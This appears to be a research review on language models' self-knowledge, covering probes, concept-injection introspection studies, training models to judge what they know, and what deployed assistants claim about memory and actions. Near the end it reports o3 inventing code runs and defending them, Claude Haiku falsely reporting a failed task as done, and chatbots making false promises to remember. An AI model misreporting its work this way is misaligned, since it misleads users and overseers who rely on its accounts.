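A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but a great deal of text connects him with Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an error comes from the same process as a correct answer, such as naming Chicago as a city where he studied, which the dataset counts as correct. It concludes that activations can't be expected to reveal the error. An error about someone the model has learned nothing about is different, because the model has nothing to retrieve.

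To separate the two kinds of error, they stopped the network from passing information from the name to the end of the question and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as a false association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as a blind guess otherwise. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly, made 1,406 false associations and guessed blindly on 7,381.

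The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Blind guesses | False associations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row suggests why probes do so well on blind guesses. Counting visits to the subject's Wikipedia page works nearly as well and doesn't require looking inside the model.

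Probes mostly miss false associations, but these were only 16% of all the errors, so a probe tested on the whole set would seem to work well. False associations were a larger share of the errors on the most popular subjects, which are the ones people usually ask about. The model answered 52% of those questions correctly, made false associations on 14% and guessed on 34%, so about three in ten errors were false associations.

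The result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues defined false associations. They selected errors that depended heavily on the name, as correct answers do, so some similarity was guaranteed. They acknowledge this, and report that false associations also resembled correct answers under changes that weren't used to assign the labels. The best probe did somewhat better than chance, and a better one may exist, so the result doesn't show that activations contain no information about truth. But these probes mainly detected whether the model was drawing on something it had learned.

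This also limits what the earlier probes show. Tamoyan and colleagues would label Obama's birthplace as known if "Honolulu" ranked among Llama's 500 most likely words, even if the model's answer was "Chicago".

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After learning to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had guessed blindly, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on questions it had answered from false associations, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

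### Whose activations predict the answer

A probe may succeed by detecting that a question is hard for every model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026) by training probes to predict one model's correct answers from another model's activations. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's successes as well as Qwen's own do, Qwen's activations provide no extra information about those successes. The main models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and each processed only the question.

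On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over another model's. The other model's activations worked about as well for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics.

But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so any sign in Llama's activations that Llama will get a question right also helps to predict that Qwen will. Ashuach and colleagues removed this effect by testing the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in every combination of model and dataset, but still none on mathematical ones. The factual advantage also grew in the later layers, as one would expect if it came from each model retrieving its own memories.

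The 5% probably overstates what an outsider is missing. Suppose Llama's activations contain a sign of whether Llama will recall a fact, and the probe has learned to use that sign to predict Qwen. On questions where the two models disagree, the sign gives the wrong prediction for Qwen, so using it lowers the outside probe's score on this test even though it helps on ordinary questions. This could only happen if the sign were specific to Llama, so the result is still reasonable evidence that each model's activations contain something about its own memory. The practical value is small, because the advantage nearly disappears on a normal mix of questions.

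Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small advantage with P(IK). In both cases researchers trained something to extract this information, so neither result shows that a model can report it unaided.

### Asking a model about a planted concept

To directly test a model's reports about its internal states, a researcher has to know what the correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted known concepts in a model's activations and asked the model about them. To get the concept of bread, he recorded the activations when the model received "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activations for other words, and treated what was left as the concept. He did this for 50 random words.

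Lindsey told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On the injection trials, Lindsey added a concept to the model's activations while it read the question and replied. Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the word for that concept. Without the last condition, a model could pass by talking about bread, for example, and then inferring from its own words that the thought had been injected.

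Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Lindsey ran the tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so they don't cover later models.

The model usually failed to detect the injected concept, sometimes in odd ways. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had affected its wording even though it didn't report the injection. Strong injections could take over the entire reply.

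Lindsey counts a description of an internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- The influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written.
- The model registers something about the state before or while describing it, and doesn't just turn an urge to say "love" into the word "love".

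Gemini's guesses about its own temperature fail the third criterion, because the model made them by reading its own sentence about elephants. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey offers indirect evidence for it. He asked the model whether it detected anything, and "yes" isn't the word he injected. To check whether injections just make a model more agreeable, he also tried them with unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no" to, and they didn't increase the number of "yes" answers.

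The prompt mattered a great deal. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had identified the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday use. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to something unrelated, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It was using its earlier activations to judge its own intentions, so Lindsey could make it give a false account of those intentions by changing the activations.

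### Detection that never reaches the answer

A model may detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model earlier in a conversation. The model normally denied that anything had happened. But clear signs of detection appeared when the researchers converted the activations of its middle layers into word scores, as though those layers were the last. These signs faded in the final layers.

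When the model was then given a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. Its ability to tell nine concepts apart also improved, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would need about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9), so the model still often got the concept wrong.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a similar effect in Gemma 3 27B to particular features. One group, in the layers after the injection, responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses a second group of "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "No". Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name suppresses a default refusal. Naming the concept depends on largely different features in later layers. It is also less impressive than detecting the concept, since adding "bread" to the activations makes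 the word "bread" more likely.

Post-training created this ability to tell injections from ordinary trials. Without post-training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials with one and about 40% of trials without one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

Post-training also seems to suppress these reports. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Models learn in post-training to deny having thoughts, so an assistant's "no" is poor evidence about what its activations contain.

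### Injection or just something unusual

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) criticizes this research and sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, beyond merely being in them. For example, no one would say that a model introspects when it uses its activations to classify a film review as positive.

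Singh and colleagues first examined an experiment by other researchers in which Llama 3.1 8B was given example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then had to label new sentences. They trained a simple classifier on the words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, and the classifier matched or beat the model. The model could therefore have succeeded just by using what the sentences had in common. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common label.

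Concept injection meets their first condition, because the planted concept does not appear in the text. But they object that in Lindsey's design, something is unusual on every trial with an injection, so a "yes" could mean that the model detected the injection or only that it detected something unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

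Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. They also often labelled the "obsession" trials as injections. This alone isn't a serious mistake, because the models could only choose between an injected thought and nothing, and someone had just tried to plant a thought. A more telling test added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama then performed at about chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original effect but failed with three options.

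Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting irregularity in general. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter those models' activations, so their critique shows that his design is ambiguous, not that his result is wrong. They accept that training could probably teach a model to tell the two kinds of trial apart, but say this wouldn't meet their second condition. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold would also pass the test.

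*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* appeared two months before the critique, and Singh and colleagues cite it as a first step towards the evidence they want. It offers some support for Lindsey because it counts against the idea that certain concepts simply push the model towards "yes". If a single direction did that, injecting a vector and injecting its opposite could not both trigger detection. For pairs of easily detected concepts, injecting the difference between their vectors triggered detection in both directions 23.3% of the time. But one would also expect a general detector of irregularities to have features that respond to many kinds of disturbance.

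For a user who wants to know whether an assistant knows something, this ambiguity matters less than what the experimenters chose to inject. A missing fact usually doesn't stand out the way an injected concept does. When Haiku credited Karpathy with someone else's paper, the question was ordinary and the name was familiar, so a model that flagged every unusual state in its own network could still have given the same wrong answer.

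## Training a model to judge its own knowledge

A developer can try to train a model to recognise which facts it lacks. One way is to train it on documents that describe what it knows and doesn't know. Another is to record which questions it answers correctly and train it to predict those results. The developer can also use reinforcement learning to reward the model for accurately judging whether it will answer a question correctly.

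### Documents that describe the model

Training a model on a description of a behaviour can change what the model does, even without examples of that behaviour. In 2023, *Taken out of context* reported fine-tuning GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "Pangolin", which answers in German. When asked to answer questions as Pangolin would, the model could do so in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies.

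A model trained only on repeats of the same description scored about 0%, compared with 2% for a model without this training. Scores were clearly higher once a tenth of the training examples were paraphrases, and the main experiments used 300 paraphrases of each description. Larger models also did better. But the test prompts named the chatbot or its maker, so the tests didn't require the model to identify itself as Pangolin.

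Later work uses far more text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 models, each trained on 10,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a particular fact as true. Under pressure from a user, these models held on to the fact better than models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt listed. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses similar documents, mixed with ordinary web text, to give models a behavioural profile.

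None of these experiments tried to teach a model which questions it can answer. Documents might work for simple facts about a product, such as its training cutoff, but they can teach a false description as easily as a true one. A general description such as "weak on share prices" is also too coarse to show which prices a model remembers. The Pangolin result suggests that a model trained on many documents about its poor medical knowledge might also start to decline medical questions it could answer.

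### Labels from the model's own answers

To teach a model about individual questions, a developer can test it and use the results as labels:

1. Ask the model each question without tools and compare its reply with the correct answer.
2. Record the result as a label. It can be 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or the share of several attempts that were right.
3. In a new conversation, show the model only the question and ask whether it can answer correctly.
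4. Adjust the model so that its judgment moves towards the label.
5. Repeat the test on questions left out of training, collecting new answers as well as new judgments.

Training a model to judge its own knowledge can also change its answers, so new answers are necessary, and the developer may need to update the labels during training.

Labels made by testing one model are partly wrong for another, so reusing them saves work but makes the second model worse at judging its own knowledge. Suppose that models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and that 50 of these are the same questions. They then succeed or fail together on 80 questions, about the rate that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions. If a developer trains A on B's labels, the labels are wrong for the other 20 questions, 10 that A can answer and 10 that it can't. Even if A learned B's labels perfectly,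 its AUROC would be only about 0.79, whereas it could reach 1 with its own labels.

Borrowed labels would be right for 80 of the 100 questions, so a developer who looked only at the share of correct judgments might not notice the problem. The judgments would be wrong on the other 20, where A differs from B, and those are the questions that require A to know something about itself.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer reported training ten open-weight models to predict how well they would answer multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability that its original version gave to the right option. Training reduced the squared difference between the prediction and this probability.

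The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on test questions rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of this gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models had to write a number, while a probe read the trained models' confidence from their activations. The trained models also could not answer the questions with the adapter on, so a product would have to switch it off before answering.

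Yax and colleagues left whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, out of training to make the test harder. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, excludes its four test datasets from training for the same reason.

### Rewards for correct judgments

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each response, and the choice of score determines what the model learns. Kale and Dhami (October 2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to improve self-knowledge without using any correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B generated tasks that they classified as feasible or infeasible, then classified each task eight more times. The reward was the share of these eight classifications that agreed with the majority. If a model classified a task as feasible six times out of eight, the reward was 0.75.

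This reward doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task, so a model that called every task feasible would always get the full reward. Kale and Dhami noticed that the models began to write overly simple or overly complex tasks, and to use wording that made agreement more likely. So they filtered out repetitive tasks and those with giveaway words such as "video", since a text-only model can't make videos.

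The reported gains of up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1 are relative to the starting scores. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen's from 39.2% to 48.3%. But this test measured whether a model's judgments agreed with its own earlier ones, which is close to what the training rewarded.

The F1 scores come from a test that used questions collected by Yin and colleagues. Half of the questions in the test had no definite answer. Llama's score rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%. If Kale and Dhami calculated F1 as Yin and colleagues did, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7%. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the models learned their own limits. It also levelled off after about 25 rounds of training.

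A reward can instead compare the model's judgment with its actual answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked each question in one conversation and asked whether the model knew the answer in another. They then gave these points:

| The model's answer | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

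The extra point for a right answer keeps the model from earning more reward by claiming not to know answers it knows. When Park and colleagues rewarded only accurate judgments, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, which made its claims of ignorance correct. Gentler training avoided this, but the model's accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%.

The method, called ESMA, searches for better weights by trial and error. It makes *N* copies of the model and adds a different set of small random changes, *ε_i*, to the weights of each. Every copy then answers both kinds of question and receives a score. The method moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

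*θ*_new = *θ* + *α* · (1/*N*) Σ *F_i* *ε_i*

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *α* sets the step size, and *F_i* is the standardised score of copy *i*, which is negative for copies that scored below average. This allows a single score to depend on two separate conversations.

The table compares training methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using general-knowledge questions. Here, *d′*, which Gondil's study of refusals also used, measures how well the model's judgments separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

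| Training | *d′* | Accuracy | Share of right answers disclaimed | Share of wrong answers claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% | 42% | 50% |
| Labels from its own answers | 0.40 | 38.8% | 70% | 18% |
| GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method | 0.70 | 42.8% | 49% | 25% |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 41.9% | 42% | 23% |

Training on labels reduced overclaims the most, but it made the model deny knowing 70% of the answers it could give. ESMA reduced overclaims almost as much without adding underclaims. But a model that refused whenever it said it didn't know would still withhold 42% of its correct answers.

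ESMA raised *d′* to between 0.89 and 1.02 on five small models, about the same as GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), neither of which had this training. It also raised the AUROC of continuous confidence scores for three sizes of Qwen, from between 0.60 and 0.68 to about 0.75.

Training a model to refuse can reduce accuracy much more. Park and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to answer questions it knows and decline the rest. Accuracy fell from 43.0% to 21.2%. The model's judgments matched its results more often (78.5%, up from 60.4%), but a model this inaccurate could reach 78.8% by always answering "I don't know". Its *d′* fell from 0.44 to −0.24, so its claims about what it knew had become slightly misleading. R-Tuning started from a version of the model without instruction training, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the figures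 in the table.

ESMA's benefits partly carried over to other questions. After training on English trivia, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's *d′* rose from 0.27 to 1.17 on one new set of questions and from 0.19 to 0.60 on another. The smallest Qwen also improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish.

But a model can have a higher *d′* and still set its threshold for saying "yes" too low. In Chinese, the trained model answered only 5.9% of questions correctly, and its judgments matched its results 8.4% of the time. These figures and its *d′* of 0.29 imply that it claimed to know about 97% of the answers, up from about 93% before training.

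### When the model learns something new

Once a model learns new facts, labels from before the update describe what it used to know, so they are in effect labels for another model. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in November 2026 whether a model's judgment of its own knowledge changes as that knowledge does. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and scored the reply as *J* = P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)).

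Researchers trained seven models on factual questions and answers, then trained them to judge their own answers. The table gives accuracy and AUROC before training, after training on facts, and after both kinds of training.

| Model | Accuracy: before → facts | AUROC: before → facts | AUROC after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 0.777 |
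| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. Qwen2.5-3B gained 12 percentage points in accuracy, while its AUROC fell by 0.220, almost to chance. The share of its correct answers that it classified as unknown rose from 68% to 86%, and the share of its wrong answers that it classified as known rose from 8% to 18%.

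The other drops were much smaller, and chance may explain some of them, since Fu and colleagues don't report repeated runs for this comparison. The two smallest models had little ability to judge their own knowledge to begin with, so their scores couldn't fall far. Still, no model clearly improved its judgment by learning facts, and the errors didn't all go in the same direction. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models began to claim knowledge they lacked more often, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by making every model more willing to claim knowledge after an update.

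One reason may be that the two kinds of training mostly affect different parts of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on facts changed the early and middle layers most, while training on judgments mainly changed the late ones. The late layers may still process signals from earlier layers as they did before the update. Judgment training after the update restored AUROC in all seven models, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

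### Training the judgment across saved versions

Fu and colleagues address this by training the judgment on several stages of the model's learning. They first have the model answer questions, then correct only the wrong part of each answer. If the model names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, they replace her name with Jane Austen's and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. They compute the loss only on the corrected words, which disturbs the model less than training on separately written answers. They save a version of the model at regular points during this process.

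Next, they ask every saved version every question and record whether it answers correctly. They attach one small adapter to each version in turn and train it to predict that version's results. For question *q* and version *t*, the label *y_qt* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The loss is

*L*(*φ*) = −(1/(*n*(*T* + 1))) Σ_q Σ_t log P(*y_qt* | *q*, *κ_t*, *φ*)

where *n* is the number of questions, the versions run from 0 to *T*, *κ_t* is what version *t* has learned, and *φ* is the adapter. In words, training penalises the adapter whenever it gives a low probability to the correct judgment, and averages this penalty over all questions and versions. Only the adapter changes, while the saved versions stay fixed.

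Suppose there are four versions of a model and only the last two can name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. The labels for that question are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If an adapter gives the same probability every time, the best it can choose is 50%, which has an average loss of 0.69. An adapter that gives 10%, 10%, 90% and 90% has an average loss of 0.11. Because the prompt is identical each time, the adapter can reach the lower loss only if its judgment depends on the version it is attached to.

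This doesn't guarantee that the adapter checks each fact. During the update, the model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 68% to 97%, so the adapter could do well by detecting a late version and saying "yes" to nearly everything. In a separate small study, the adapter's AUROC stayed above 0.80 for every version, but later versions made more overclaims on new questions. The adapter could still rank the questions, but it said "yes" too often.

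A final stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model to act on its judgment. The model writes some reasoning, decides whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. It earns 2 points for a correct answer and loses 2 for attempting a question it can't answer. It earns 0.5 for declining such a question with a good explanation, and loses 1 for declining a question it could answer.

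These points determine how sure the model should be before it answers. If it has a probability *p* of knowing the answer, it can expect 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points for answering and 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* for declining, assuming its explanation is acceptable. Answering is better when *p* is above about 45%. A hospital might want a much higher threshold, but the model would then decline more questions that it could answer.

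The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions that the update didn't include.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of wrong answers claimed | Share of right answers disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| Facts learned through corrected answers | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| Judgment trained across versions | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
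| Final stage | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Training the judgment across versions accounts for most of the improvement. After training, the model overclaimed less than before, but it disclaimed about 50% more right answers. It still claimed to know 43% of the answers it got wrong. The small gain in accuracy is unreliable, because repeated runs of the final stage averaged 68.0%. AUROC varied much less, averaging 0.811.

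Ordinary training on the same facts did much worse, reducing accuracy on these questions to 54.6% and AUROC to 0.519. Three further runs with slightly different settings had an average AUROC of 0.627, so the usual drop is probably smaller than in the first run. An existing method for training confidence also reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, although it lowered accuracy to 62.2%. The case for the new method therefore depends on keeping the model's judgment of its own knowledge accurate after an update, since it has no clear advantage when that knowledge stays the same.

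Fu and colleagues also updated the model three times with different facts. They kept one adapter fixed after the first update and retrained another each time.

| Update | AUROC, fixed | AUROC, retrained | Wrong answers claimed, fixed | Wrong answers claimed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 68.8% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75.2% | 19.5% |

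The fixed adapter's AUROC fell only slightly, but its overclaims rose sharply. This means it still ranked the questions fairly well, but its threshold had become far too low. A developer might fix much of this by raising the threshold after each update, without retraining the adapter. The retrained adapter's fall in overclaims is also hard to judge, because Fu and colleagues don't report how many right answers it disclaimed after these updates.

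Three updates are too few to show whether the judgment would stay accurate through years of changes. The researchers didn't test whether the model remembered facts from earlier updates. After each update, the model's accuracy on new questions was slightly below the original 67.2%. The main results come from a model with 7 billion parameters answering short factual questions. On a second question set, Natural Questions, the full procedure raised AUROC only from 0.629 to 0.647. Two older Llama 2 models learned facts but stayed at an AUROC of 0.500 even after judgment training.

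Developers can also change individual facts by editing the weights directly. When Fu and colleagues edited 200 facts this way, accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, but AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. They didn't test their remedy after such an edit.

### Self-monitoring or a map of hard questions

A model can judge its own knowledge well by learning which subjects it usually gets right, without checking whether it remembers a particular fact. A teacher might similarly learn that a pupil is good at geography but bad at chemistry. Yax and colleagues tested what their models had learned by comparing the predictions with two properties of the original models' answers.

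One was accuracy, the probability of the right option. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* = −Σ *p_i* log *p_i* is the entropy of their probabilities. If a model gives one option 97% and each of the other three 1%, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

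The training labels contained only accuracy, but the predictions often followed consistency more closely. On medical questions from subjects left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. In arithmetic, where the training and test questions were very similar, the predictions correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

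When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic with questions about science and medicine, the models' predictions also tracked the consistency of their answers. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely the predictions matched consistency. The models apparently learned how accurate they were on familiar kinds of question, as well as a more general signal of how consistent their answers were.

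That general signal is a form of self-monitoring because it depends on the particular model's probabilities, but it doesn't give the model privileged access because outsiders can also measure it. It also can't detect mistakes the model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues suggest that this limit may be unavoidable, since a model can learn a false statement from its training text as firmly as a true one.

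Fu and colleagues found similar signs in their trained model. On 1,149 questions that it had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, its average *J* was 0.41 when the wrong answers were mostly different and 0.81 when they were mostly the same. Adding unrelated words before a question reduced the average *J* from 0.60 to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. Adding false sentences on the right subject instead raised it to 0.77, although accuracy fell slightly. This resembles Koriat's account, in which wrong fragments strengthen the feeling of knowing. The researchers didn't run the same tests on the original model, so the training may not have caused this sensitivity.

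Researchers can teach a model new facts to test whether it has learned more than which questions tend to be difficult. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on questions about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, *d′* rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model's judgments draw on its internal state and not just on how familiar a question looks.

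The other figures make this conclusion doubtful. After ESMA, the model answered 51.09% of the fictional questions correctly, and its judgments of whether it knew the answers matched its results 48.97% of the time. Answering "no" every time would have matched 48.91% of the time. Together with the reported *d′*, these figures imply that the model said "yes" to only about one question in a thousand. It therefore denied knowing nearly all of the answers it had learned, and the higher *d′* depends on very few "yes" replies.

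A better test would randomly split a set of invented facts in half and teach each half to a different copy of a model. Researchers would train both copies to judge their knowledge of other subjects, then ask each copy which of the invented facts it knows. If the copies judged only by how hard a question seems, they would make the same claims, because the questions are the same. If each copy mostly claimed to know the facts it had learned, its judgments would have to depend on its own training. To rule out the possibility that a copy was only recognizing names, the researchers could also give it text that mentions the names from the other half without the answers.

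Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, specifically how much more or less often each would answer "yes" than a typical model. The rates were similar across models, but the differences from the average were barely related, so knowing how models generally behave was little help in predicting those differences. Researchers could adapt this label to ordinary knowledge by training a model to predict which questions it answers better or worse than other models of similar ability.

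## What deployed systems say they can remember, open and do

Training can improve a model's judgment of which questions it can answer, because both the judgment and the answers come from its weights. Whether an assistant can open a file or save a note depends on the software around the model, and users can often turn off a memory feature between conversations.

Suppose two products run the same model with the same system prompt, but only one of them saves notes. A user tells both assistants to remember a penicillin allergy. The weights and context window are identical in both products, so the model promises to remember with the same probability *q*. The promise is true only in the product that saves notes, so the model's accuracy is *q* there and 1 − *q* in the other, which averages 50% whatever *q* is. More training could change *q*, but it would change it in both products. Baldelli and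 colleagues' proof about Hangman has the same form.

The model can do better only if something in its context window differs between the products. The developer can state which features are available, or the model can try to save a note and read the result. An agent may also hold a password that opens a folder its operator wants it to leave alone. Testing the password would show that the agent can open the folder, but not whether it is allowed to.

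### Promises to remember

An assistant can promise to remember something when nothing has saved it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In one of their examples, a chatbot promised to "consciously work to incorporate more proactive questioning into our conversation". The chatbot could keep that promise in a new conversation only if the product had saved a note.

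Another person in the logs complained that the model gave contradictory answers about whether it had access: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't". Both answers could have been true at different times if a setting had changed. The model could also have been guessing each time, and the wording of its answers wouldn't show which explanation was right.

Some of these users made their own form of memory for the chatbot. One asked it for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A simpler explanation is that the pasted text was in the context window each time, just as a product's saved notes would be. The personality may well have carried over between conversations, but the chatbot's explanation was false.

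The opposite error is to deny a memory feature that exists. To measure both errors, a tester could ask the same questions with the feature on and off, and count an answer as right only if it matched the setting. An assistant that always promised to remember would score 50%, as would one that always said it forgets everything. If the tester used only one setting, one of these assistants would score 100%.

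Developers can also instruct the model to check for notes from earlier work. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a memory tool that lets Claude read and write files stored by the developer's own software. The tool comes with an instruction to look in the memory folder before doing anything else, and to assume that the context may be reset at any moment. A model that follows the instruction doesn't need to know in advance whether it has worked on a project before, because it can check the folder for notes.

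### How much room is left

An agent that works for hours also needs to know how much space is left in its context window, which is the limit minus the tokens already used. A network might be able to estimate how many tokens it has used, but the limit is a product setting that can differ between customers using the same model.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, receives its total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update on what remains after each tool call. The model can therefore report its remaining context correctly just by reading a number.

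A model that has the number may still use it badly. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reported in September 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of room. Its estimates were precise but too low, and it often had plenty left. Cognition gave the model a window of a million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, and the model then worked normally.

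If Cognition is right about the cause, the model's behaviour depended more on its estimate of the budget than on the budget itself, and the company fixed the behaviour by making that estimate less accurate. This is one company's experience with its own product, and it gave no error rates. The problem also differs from the loss of consistency in long contexts that Kumari reports, because a model can accurately estimate how much room it has and still use the earlier text badly.

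### Actions that never happened

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so in those tests. In one conversation it said it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. When users challenged such claims, the model often defended them with more invented details.

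A human programmer could truthfully have made the claim about the laptop, so the model may have been filling in what a person doing the task would have done, as Gemini did when it claimed to have read its poem about elephants aloud. This kind of error doesn't require an intention to deceive, but it gives the user nothing useful.

Transluce suggested another cause that is specific to reasoning models. The software discards the model's private reasoning after each turn, as in the Hangman games. When a user asks how the model got an earlier answer, it has only the answer to work from. It could truthfully reply that the record is gone, but a plausible story is an easier continuation of the visible text.

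An agent can also attempt a task and then falsely claim to have completed it. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested nine models as agents on 224 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and organising files. The agents wrote code that called copies of four commercial services, including Slack and Google Calendar. A program scored them by comparing each service's database before and after the task, so an agent's claim to have finished did not affect its score.

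In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in a "hub", a feature that the file service Box had opened to outside programs in July 2025. The tool was available in both runs, but Haiku had the documentation it needed to use it only in the second. In the first run, it tried a different feature, received empty responses and reported success anyway. In the second, it created the hub, added the files and checked the contents.

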